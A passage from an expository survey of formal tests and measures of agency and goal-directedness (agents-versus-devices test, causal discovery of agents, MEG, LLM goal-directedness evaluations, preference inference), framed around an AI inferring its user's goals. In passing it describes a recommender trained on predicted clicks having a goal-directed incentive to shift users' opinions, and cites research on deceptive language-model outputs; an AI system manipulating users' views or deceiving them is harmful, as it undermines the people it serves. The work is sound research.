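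For the devices, the context "empty square ahead, last move right" came up four times, and the robot went right three times and up once. This contributes $3!\,3!\,1!/7! = 1/140$. After that it met two new contexts once each, first an empty square and then the balloon ahead of it, with "up" as its last move. Each contributes 1/4, so the total is 1/2240. The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore

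$$\frac{9/896}{9/896+1/2240}=\frac{45}{47}\approx 0.96$$

The main evidence is the robot's turn from going right to going up. Nothing in front of the robot changed when it turned, so a purely reactive rule does not predict the turn, but the position of the red balloon does.

### The gridworld trajectories

Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. Devices had 24 contexts, which allow nearly 300 trillion deterministic rules. The researchers steered a triangle along various paths and computed how well each class explained them. The scores are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so lower is better. A score that is lower by 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of that class.

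| Path | Device score | Agent score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 4 in a billion |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | 99.999% |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | below 1 in 10 million |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | above 99.999% |
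| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

For the wall-following path, the paper's final probability does not match the two scores, but it is below 1 in 10 million either way.

Most of these results agree with common sense, but the path to the blue balloon is more surprising. The triangle took 30 more steps than the shortest route, which takes 36, yet this path is stronger evidence of agency than the direct run to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. They did not compare the results with human observers' judgements, but say that doing so would be informative.

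The 92% for "device" on random moves only means that devices explained the path slightly better than agents did, because the test assumes that every system is one or the other. Both explained it poorly, since a model that treats each move as a roll of a fair four-sided die would give any path of 100 moves a score of 138.6, which is better than the score of either class.

### How much depends on the priors

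Orseau and colleagues argue that the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" fully explains the triangle's wall-following path, and that once we see this, it is less tempting to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls. They may be right, but their experiment could not have favoured the wall-avoiding description, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals.

Changing the prior over goals can reverse a result. The test of the path that changes direction used a prior under which an agent may switch goals, with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. Without switching, the agent score for the same path is 92.14, and the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. People often change their goals, so an AI looking for the woman at the terminal would need the prior that allows switching.

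The results also depend on the choice of devices. In the experiments, devices know only their last move and the square ahead, while agents plan with their exact position on a complete map. Part of the evidence for agency therefore shows only that the triangle responds to where it is. A device with a table of positions and moves could follow the same paths, though the observer would have to give such tables some prior weight.

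A universal prior would avoid these hand-picked lists. Orseau and colleagues suggest the Solomonoff prior for both classes, which for agents amounts to running AIXI backwards, inferring a utility function from behaviour. But a device can contain a planner. If a planner takes $c$ bits to write down, any agent it can imitate can also be described as a device using only about $c$ more bits. The odds in favour of "agent" can therefore never rise much above $2^c$ to 1, however long the AI watches. On a reference machine with a planner built in, $c$ would be small and the test could hardly ever favour agents.

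They therefore consider the speed prior, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. This penalises devices for the time they spend planning, but not agents, whose planning is built into the formalism, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest a prior of $2^{-2\ell(u)}$ for a utility function of length $\ell(u)$, instead of $2^{-\ell(u)}$. This reduces the prior weight of a 20-bit utility function by a factor of about a million. They offer this only as an example and give no reason for a factor of exactly two in the exponent.

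Two later measures do not need a list of devices. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) gives algorithms for the prediction-based definition that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways of drawing a policy at random. One picks a random reward function and then a policy nearly optimal for it, and the other picks any policy. The ratio of the probabilities of drawing a given policy in these two ways serves the same purpose as the odds of 45 to 2 in the robot example.

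Xu and Rivera estimate this ratio with a classifier. They generated 10,000 environments with ten states each, solved half of them for an optimal policy and chose random policies for the rest. The most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which high-scoring policies did less often. They also fine-tuned Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B, either on all the tokens in a text or on only a few. A classifier could distinguish the resulting models by their internal activations, even on a new set of maths problems. A language model is far more complex than a small grid, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the experiment assumes sparse training signals correspond to goal-directedness.

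### Mistakes and false beliefs

The formula for imperfect agents allows $\varepsilon$ to be as high as 1, which describes an agent that always takes the wrong action. In the robot example, one ninth of the probability for "agent" therefore comes from an agent that wants the green balloon and moves away from it at every step. An AI using this prior would take seriously the idea that the woman wants the opposite of whatever she chooses. Limiting $\varepsilon$ to small values would largely fix this, but it would also exclude people who really are bad at getting what they want.

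The formula also assigns every mistake the same probability, so choosing a ticket that costs a penny too much is as likely as choosing one to the wrong city. People usually make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and they tend to repeat the same mistakes.

Agents can also act sensibly on false beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a delivery drone whose map mislabels a motorway as its destination, so it sets a pizza down in traffic. An observer with a correct map would conclude that the drone was making a mistake or wanted the pizza in the road. The general theory in *Agents and Devices* allows an agent to be uncertain about its environment and to learn, but in the experiments every agent knows the true map.

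### Where the system ends

Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs. This assumption causes no problems in the gridworld, because the triangle is the only thing that moves. In a world of particles, the AI would have to decide where the woman's boundary is before it could run the test, and that decision could change both the probability that she is an agent and the goal the AI infers for her.

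Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, argues that a fixed loop of perception and action is too restrictive as a starting point, and that a theory must first identify the things that could be agents. He proposes looking for patterns in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. Living organisms fit this description, since half an organism is much rarer than a whole one. Soap bubbles also fit it, so he treats the condition as a first step and adds definitions of action and perception. He worked through examples with only two variables, and the calculation is infeasible for large systems without significant approximations.

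### Checking beliefs for consistency

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) checks a system's internal states instead of comparing predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world and must act on its beliefs about it. An interpretation assigns a belief $\psi(m)$ to each internal state $m$ and must meet two conditions. When an input changes the internal state, the assigned belief must change as Bayes' rule requires. The system's output must also always be the best action given the assigned belief.

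One example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. It outputs 2 if the number is at least 0.1188, and 1 otherwise. We can interpret the number as the machine's credence that a hidden variable has the value 1. Under this interpretation, each input changes the number exactly as Bayes' rule would, and the outputs are optimal for a decision problem that Sondik published in 1978.

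This check needs no prior over devices, and it allows false beliefs, because the imagined problem need not match the machine's real surroundings. But it takes the boundary as given and requires exact Bayesian updating and optimal choices. A person whose finger slips doesn't act optimally, so the definition tolerates even less error from the woman at the terminal than the 2018 test does. Biehl and Virgo present it as one example of a definition and don't claim that it is realistic for living organisms.

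### A goal for every deterministic system

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) return to outward behaviour and ask which goals and beliefs an observer could consistently attribute to a system. They combine the two in a "teleo-environment", an imagined world that emits a signal, hidden from the system, whenever the system succeeds. The system's policy is optimal if it maximises the probability of succeeding at least once.

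Every policy is optimal for some utility function. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves the stronger result that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment. For the stone that lies still, this could be a world where it has a 3/4 chance of success at every step as long as it has never moved, and where a single movement makes success impossible from then on. The stone is certain to succeed eventually. Any system that might move has some chance of doing so before its first success, so it is less likely to succeed.

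McGregor and colleagues present this result as a challenge to the 2018 test, because optimality alone cannot separate agents from devices. Kosoy's complexity penalty, a remedy for contrived utility functions, also works here, because a description of the stone's imagined world has to include the stone's whole policy. But the theorem shows that the test depends entirely on its prior to separate the two classes, and the new framework has no equivalent of a prior. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework cannot rank one attribution above another, and they suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what real agents can compute or remember.

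They illustrate the effect of such limits with a driver who has no memory and wants to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits. If he always turns off, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never does, he stays on the motorway. His only optimal policy is to toss a fair coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. An observer who saw only the coin tosses might well class him as a device, as the gridworld test did with random moves.

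Their framework also shows how a goal can distort the beliefs that an observer infers. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once in two steps, and has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first. If it succeeded, action A would bring a second success. If it failed, only action B can still bring success. The agent can't tell whether it succeeded, so it should choose B. An observer who ignored the first step might conclude that the agent believes it is in a situation where only B works, although the agent should consider this only 10% likely.

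### What a doorstop believes

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to systems that keep something within limits, such as a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25°C. It revises Conant and Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it.

Let $G$ be the set of acceptable combinations of the regulator's state and the environment's state. The regulator is good if $G$ contains a non-empty set $R$ that the regulator and environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can interpret the regulator in state $r$ as believing that the environment is in one of the states that $R$ pairs with $r$. For example, if $R$ pairs "heater on" only with temperatures from 19 to 22°C, the observer can interpret a thermostat whose heater is on as believing that the room is in that range. Virgo and colleagues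 prove that these beliefs always change consistently with what the regulator senses, though it may forget some information. They also prove that the regulator, interpreted this way, always believes its goal is satisfied.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its single belief, that everything is within $R$, never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They don't yet have a measure of how trivial an interpretation is, and an AI would need one to tell the woman from the doorstop.

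They also say the observer has to choose which system to treat as an agent, where its boundary lies, what its goal is, and how it pursues that goal. They suggest we could remove the observer by studying every possible boundary, goal and method together, or by scoring the choices numerically. An AI that has to find its user is itself the observer, so it could make these choices using its own prior. But two AIs with different priors could then disagree about whether the same room contained an agent.

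## A causal test for agents

The result of the 2018 test for agents and devices depends on the observer's prior. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment instead. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. If the "buy" and "cancel" buttons swapped functions and somebody told the woman at the terminal, she would press the other button. Her chair would behave the same whatever the buttons did, so it is not an agent under this definition.

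Kenton and colleagues contrast a firm with a rock. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock might happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. They argue that the 2018 test could wrongly classify this rock as an agent, because it uses only the system's actual behaviour. They add that the test can tell us little about a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, since no goal can shorten a description that is already one bit long.

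### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. An experimenter finds the arrows by intervening, which means setting a variable and overriding its usual causes. Pushing a barometer's needle to "storm" does not bring rain, so there is no arrow from the needle to the weather, even though the two are correlated.

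Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which describes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. In their simplest example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse may slip the opposite way, and one of the outer squares contains cheese. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice $D$, its final position $X$, and its utility $U$, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The mechanism $\tilde X$ is how slippery the ice is, $\tilde U$ is how likely the cheese is to be on the right, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule.

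Suppose the mouse faces this choice many times and learns from earlier rounds. If an experimenter changes the ice for every round, they intervene on a mechanism, and the mouse can adapt. Lifting the mouse into the left square in one round is instead an intervention on $X$, which the mouse has no chance to adapt to.

### The mouse on the ice

At first, the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The experimenter then changes one mechanism at a time and waits for the mouse to settle on a rule:

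| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Mouse's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | left |

The procedure uses experiments like these to label the variables:

1. **Draw the arrows.** The experimenter holds everything fixed except two variables, changes one of them and checks whether the other responds. This gives the ordinary arrows $D \to X \to U$ and an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable. The table adds two arrows between mechanisms, $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ and $\tilde U \to \tilde D$, because the mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese.
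2. **Separate ends from means.** The experimenter hands out the cheese by lottery, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Nothing in the graph depends on $U$, so there is no similar link to cut for the cheese, and $\tilde U \to \tilde D$ remains.
3. **Check that the response is about consequences.** The experimenter lets a coin decide where the mouse goes, whatever it chooses. The mouse now stops adapting to where the cheese is, so it was adapting because its choice had effects. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both this check and the previous one "terminal".
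4. **Label the variables.** A terminal arrow leads from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$, so $U$ is a utility and $D$ is a decision. They belong to the same agent because a terminal arrow connects them. $X$ is neither.

The procedure does not require us to assume in advance that the mouse wants cheese. It also helps with part of the problem of grain that Rajcic and Søgaard raised. If the woman learned that the train no longer stopped in her sister's town and lost interest in the fare, the ticket was only a means. The procedure helps less with deciding whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, because the answer depends on which variables the graph includes.

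### A recommender that changes its users

The procedure gives a more surprising result for systems that recommend videos or articles. These systems may push users towards extreme views, because extreme users' clicks are easier to predict. In 2021 Tom Everitt, a co-author of *Discovering Agents*, and others proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. In their causal graph, no path led from the recommendation through the user's changed opinion to the reward, so they concluded that the system had no incentive to change anyone's opinion.

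Kenton and colleagues point out that companies commonly build these user models from past clicks. Suppose an experimenter changed how people react to angry videos, so that watching them made people calmer. The company's data would change, and so would the number of clicks the model predicts for each video. A recommender trained on those predictions would then choose different videos. The mechanism graph therefore has a path from how people's opinions respond to content, through the reward, to the recommender's policy. Under the causal definition, the system influences its users in a goal-directed way. If the predictions came from a source that did not depend on users' reactions, this path would disappear, but the ordinary graph would be the same.

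### What the theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph, including which decisions and utilities belong to which agent, under five assumptions:

1. If we link each decision to the utilities of the same agent that it can affect, every connected group consists of one whole agent, with at least one decision and one utility.
2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent acts optimally in every situation, given what the others do.
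3. An agent with several equally good rules always picks the same one, using a fixed order of preference.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. Experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The theorem applies to systems that already consist of ideal agents, and shows that experiments can identify them. The woman is not an ideal agent, because her finger can slip. The procedure can still find every decision under weaker conditions, mainly that the agent cares enough about the outcome and can learn about the changes, but it may then also label some things as decisions that aren't.

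Breaking the first assumption causes a serious problem for an AI that serves a user. In an assistance game, a person and a robot share the same utility, but only the person knows what it is, and the robot learns about it by watching her. The procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. So if an AI adopted the person's goals, the procedure could no longer tell the two apart. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this by changing how the procedure groups decisions.

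### Why a frozen policy can fail

If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent under this definition. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. A policy produced by reinforcement learning also usually fails the test, because it stays fixed after training. The training process passes, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues consider this important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

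The causal test differs in kind from treating an agent as a program, whether "program" means the function, the text or the process. Suppose two robots run the same text, which makes them drive to a charger on the left, but one robot's text came from training and the other's came by chance from a random character generator. The robots compute the same function, so they would do the same thing in every situation. But if the charger had been on the right, training would have produced a different program, while the generator's output would not have changed. An AI that used the bridge transform to find out which programs the universe runs would still have to find out where those programs came from.

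The result also depends on how the modeller distinguishes an observation from a change of mechanism. If the woman's policy covers everything she has ever observed, the news about the swapped buttons is another observation, and her policy already determines how she responds to it. In that sense her policy is as fixed as the thermostat's. She passes the test because a decision rule in the graph covers only the inputs that the modeller has drawn, and the news is not one of them.

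Language models raise the same difficulty. Their parameters usually don't change after training, but they can adapt when a prompt tells them that left and right have swapped. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) turns the causal definition into a matter of degree by grading systems on how they generate actions, represent the effects of those actions, and adapt when the effects change. In their comparison, a thermostat cannot adapt at all. A language model adapts to its context but has only correlations between prompts and responses, while a human can imagine alternatives and revise how they learn. Miehling and colleagues argue for these grades but do not measure them.

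### Choosing variables and running the experiments

Kenton and colleagues show that the choice of variables affects which ones count as decisions and which as utilities. Their example has three variables: a blueprint, the thermometer that a factory builds from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. If the graph includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. If the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out only the readings, the thermometer becomes the utility.

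The number of agents can also change with the graph's level of detail. In actor-critic, a common design for reinforcement learning, one component predicts rewards and another chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The procedure finds two agents in a detailed graph of this system and one in a coarser graph. It might likewise find one agent or several in the woman's brain. An AI whose hypothesis describes only particles would have to choose the graph's variables itself.

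MacDermott, another co-author of *Discovering Agents*, later objected that the paper does not define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model of a mouse can be written with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version with them.

The experiments would also be impossible to perform on a real person. The woman would have to live through many versions of buying a ticket, including some in which her choices had no effect, and settle on a rule for each. An experimenter would have to prevent the visit from having any further effects to find out whether she values seeing her sister for its own sake. An AI could intervene inside its own hypotheses and calculate how she would respond. That would spare the real woman, but it might require detailed simulations of her, and under infra-Bayesian physicalism any distress in those simulations would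 be as real as hers.

### Measuring goal-directedness by prediction

MacDermott's prediction-based measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, does not need mechanism variables and gives a score instead of a yes or no. For a given utility function and level of success, it constructs the policy that achieves this level but is otherwise as random as possible. In standard sequential decision problems, a single number $\beta$ distinguishes these policies. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ increases, better actions become more likely. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

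$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t\,|\,s_t)-\log\tfrac{1}{A}\Big)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the action that the system takes in state $s_t$, and $A$ is the number of possible actions. The score measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the system than random guessing does.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese, there is no ice, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that action a probability of 80%, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual choice is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott notes that adding a minus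 sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance would distinguish these two mice.

This model suits people better than the 2018 formula, because it makes serious mistakes less likely than minor ones. The score also stays the same if we double the utility function or add a constant to it, and it is zero for any outcome that the system can't affect. However, if a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome. So we can't use the measure to separate means from ends, as we could with the mouse experiments.

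MacDermott tested the measure in a small grid with a cliff along one edge, where wind sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. The agent followed an optimal policy, and the target area varied from one to four squares. MacDermott calculated one score using the true reward and another using a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

| Target squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
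|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger target is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal. However, the score rises slightly again at four squares. The second score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest target squares, as if only those were rewarded. With one target square, the network's score is below the score for the true reward, which is possible because the search can miss the best utility function.

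The choice of variables also affects this score. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a goal defined over its own actions, so MacDermott warns that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. The score covers only the situations a system actually reaches, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores.

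### Tests on language models

A low score might mean that a system does not pursue the goal, or that it tries and lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two with a different measure:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities}-\text{random result}}$$

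In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, but each measurement of a block's height has an error of around 10%. The researchers asked each model to estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured every block with the same accuracy. In a hypothetical case where random towers average 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 17 cm and its actual towers average 16.5 cm, the model scores 0.75 because it gains 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random.

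Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but then continued with only one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property. But a low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because its developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, and it would then be balancing that goal against building the tower.

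In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examined a model's internals. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They used ten random grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, with ten runs on each grid. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on grids 7 squares wide to 78.7% on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

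They then trained a classifier to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activations, and it identified around 70% of the squares correctly. When the model made a wrong move, the move was optimal on the reconstructed map 57.9% of the time on average. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of these errors come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. The figure probably overstates how many, because two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid, so some matches will occur by chance. When they altered the activations directly, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once. They have therefore not yet shown that the reconstructed map causes the model's moves.

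In grids with a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt.

In both studies, the researchers supplied the main goal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reserves the word "agency" for behaviour driven by the system's own objective. The paper argues that if an instruction gives a model a reason to deceive someone, the instruction already explains the deception. Its authors know of no experiment in which deceptive behaviour establishes that a model has its own objective. A language model sent to buy a ticket for the woman at the terminal might adapt to every change in the fares and pass the causal test. An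 AI looking for its user would still have to trace the goal back to her.

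## Scoring a program's agency and inferring its goals

Suppose an AI has used the bridge transform to find the program that the woman at the terminal is running. It has her whole policy but still needs to know whether this policy belongs to an agent and which utility function the agent is pursuing. Kosoy proposed two scores that are meant to answer both questions from the program alone. They improve on an older measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores policies but doesn't infer goals.

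### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter imagine placing a policy $\pi$ in every environment that a computer can simulate. Each environment $\mu$ pays rewards, and $V^\pi_\mu$ is the total reward that the policy can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The policy's intelligence is a weighted sum of these results:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^\pi_\mu$$

where $K(\mu)$ is the environment's description complexity. AIXI has the highest score, provided that it uses the same universal computer as the measure.

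Legg-Hutter scores depend heavily on the choice of universal computer. Suppose a computer gives over 90% of the weight to an environment that gives full reward to any program that only ever presses the left button, and nothing to any program that begins with the right. A program that always presses left then scores over 0.9, and one that starts by pressing right scores below 0.1, however well it does in every other environment. Kosoy points out that on some universal computers AIXI itself would repeat one action forever, to avoid the risk that any other action leads to an inescapable hell. For description complexity, switching computers makes at most a constant difference, which becomes negligible as complexity grows. Legg-Hutter scores never exceed 1, so they can't outgrow the computer's effect in this way.

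The measure also takes the reward as given, so an AI that is trying to infer the reward can't apply it directly. Searching all utility functions for the one that the policy serves best doesn't solve this, because every policy $\pi$ is optimal for a contrived function $U_\pi$, which gives 1 to histories that follow $\pi$ exactly and 0 to all others. A contrived prior causes a similar problem. If the woman were certain that any departure from her usual behaviour would lead to disaster, her policy would be optimal for almost any goal.

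### Why simplicity alone does not separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to infer her preferences. They assume that the AI already knows the person's whole policy and how her environment works, so it has nothing more to learn from watching her.

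They describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$. The reward function $R$ represents what she wants, and the planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy. All her biases and limitations belong to the planner. A pair is compatible with her policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. The argument then has five steps:

1. **Every reward function is possible.** For any $R$, there is a compatible planner that ignores $R$ and always returns $\pi$.
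2. **This ignorance can be costly.** An AI's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible result. Whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.
3. **Some absurd pairs are very simple.** Given $\pi$, a few extra bits are enough to construct a pair in which she wants nothing and acts by reflex. A few bits also suffice for a pair in which each of her actions is its own reward, or one in which she wants to do anything except what she does and always picks the worst action.
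4. **No compatible pair is much simpler.** Anyone who has a compatible pair can obtain $\pi$ by applying the planner to the reward function. A pair can therefore be at most slightly shorter than the shortest description of $\pi$, and the absurd pairs are at most slightly longer.
5. **Reversing a sensible pair costs almost nothing.** If $(p,R)$ is compatible, so is $(-p,-R)$, where the planner $-p$ treats every reward function as its opposite. A woman who is fairly good at finding cheap tickets therefore has nearly the same description as one who wants expensive tickets and is fairly bad at finding them.

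These results depend on the programming language. In a rigged language, the single symbol "0" could fully describe the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

They also conjecture that a sensible pair is considerably longer than the absurd ones. They can't prove this, because a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and finding one would probably solve the original problem. Their evidence is that people's biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every such effect and classify each one as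 a mistake or a preference. These classifications vary between cultures, and one person's answers can change with the order of the questions, so the classification seems to contain information that the policy doesn't.

To use invented numbers, suppose the woman's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, so each absurd pair also takes about 1,000. If a sensible pair takes 1,300, a simplicity prior makes each absurd pair $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, times as probable as the sensible one.

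People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, which nobody could deduce from behaviour, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and think an AI might need only a few of them to infer the rest from data.

### Comparing a program with random policies

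Kosoy and Appel's 2021 post on infra-Bayesian physicalism scores a program $G$ by how rarely a randomly drawn policy does at least as well:

$$g(G\,|\,\xi;\zeta,L)=-\log \Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\Big[L_{\text{pol}}(\ulcorner G\urcorner,\pi,\zeta)\le L_{\text{pol}}(\ulcorner G\urcorner,G^*,\zeta)\Big]$$

Here $\xi$ is the distribution the random policies are drawn from, $\zeta$ is the prior over hypotheses, and $L$ is a loss function. $G^*$ is the policy that $G$ computes, and $L_{\text{pol}}(\ulcorner G\urcorner,\pi,\zeta)$ is the worst expected loss if the program with the text $\ulcorner G\urcorner$ followed $\pi$. With logarithms to base 2, a program scores 10 bits if only one random policy in 1,024 can match it, and about 20 bits if only one in a million can.

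The formula includes the program's text because a goal can refer to the agent who has it. Unlike "maximise Alice's happiness", the goal "maximise my own happiness" means something different for each program that has it.

No program can have an infinite score, so this theory has no obvious counterpart to AIXI. Kosoy and Appel expect that scores can be arbitrarily high, because a program could read its own text and search by brute force for a policy within any chosen margin of the best one.

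So far the loss function is given. *PreDCA*, another researcher's summary of Kosoy's ideas, includes a rule for inferring it. Written with utility instead of loss, the probability that $G$ has the utility function $U$ is

$$\Pr[U]\;\propto\;\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[U(\ulcorner G\urcorner,\pi)\ge U(\ulcorner G\urcorner,G^*)\big]}$$

The numerator favours simple goals, and the denominator favours goals that $G$ serves unusually well.

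Whether this excludes contrived goals depends on $\xi$. A reader of *PreDCA* asked what would happen if $\xi$ made all series of actions equally likely. Suppose the woman's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and covers 10,000 yes-or-no choices. The contrived function $U_\pi$ also takes about 1,000 bits to describe, but only one random series in $2^{10{,}000}$ matches her choices exactly, so it scores about $10{,}000 - 1{,}000 = 9{,}000$ bits. A sensible goal, such as a cheap ticket that arrives by noon, might take 150 bits to describe. Many of her choices don't affect the ticket, so perhaps one random series in $2^{2{,}000}$ does as well as she does, and the goal scores only 1,850 bits, which is 7,150 fewer than the contrived function.

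Adding an action to $U_\pi$ when four equally likely actions are available raises its complexity by two bits and divides the denominator by four, so the two effects cancel. Another reader counted only one bit per action, and so argued that contrived functions score highest whenever more than two actions are available. Contrived functions do score highest when a short program produces a long series of actions, as in the example, and a human life probably fits that description.

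The solution is to draw the random policies from a simplicity prior as well. A random policy then matches the woman exactly with a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000}$, so the contrived function gains 1,000 bits but loses the 1,000 bits needed to describe it. If the shortest program that gets cheap tickets as well as she does takes 400 bits, a random policy does as well with a probability of about $2^{-400}$. The sensible goal therefore gains 400 bits and loses the 150 needed to describe it, for a net score of 250.

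### Subtracting the complexity of the goal

Kosoy's algorithmic descriptive agency measure, or ADAM, from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, applies the same idea directly to programs and doesn't fix the agent's prior in advance. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi'\,:\;\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]}K(\pi')\;-\;K(U,M)\Big)$$

$U$ is a computable utility function that gives every infinite history of actions and observations a value between 0 and 1. $M$ is a universal computer, and $\zeta_M$ is the Solomonoff prior based on it, so the choice of $M$ sets the agent's prior beliefs. The minimum is the length of the shortest program whose policy does at least as well as $\pi$ at the goal $U$, judged by those beliefs. We subtract $K(U,M)$, the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the prior together, from this length. The score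 is the supremum of this difference over all goals and priors.

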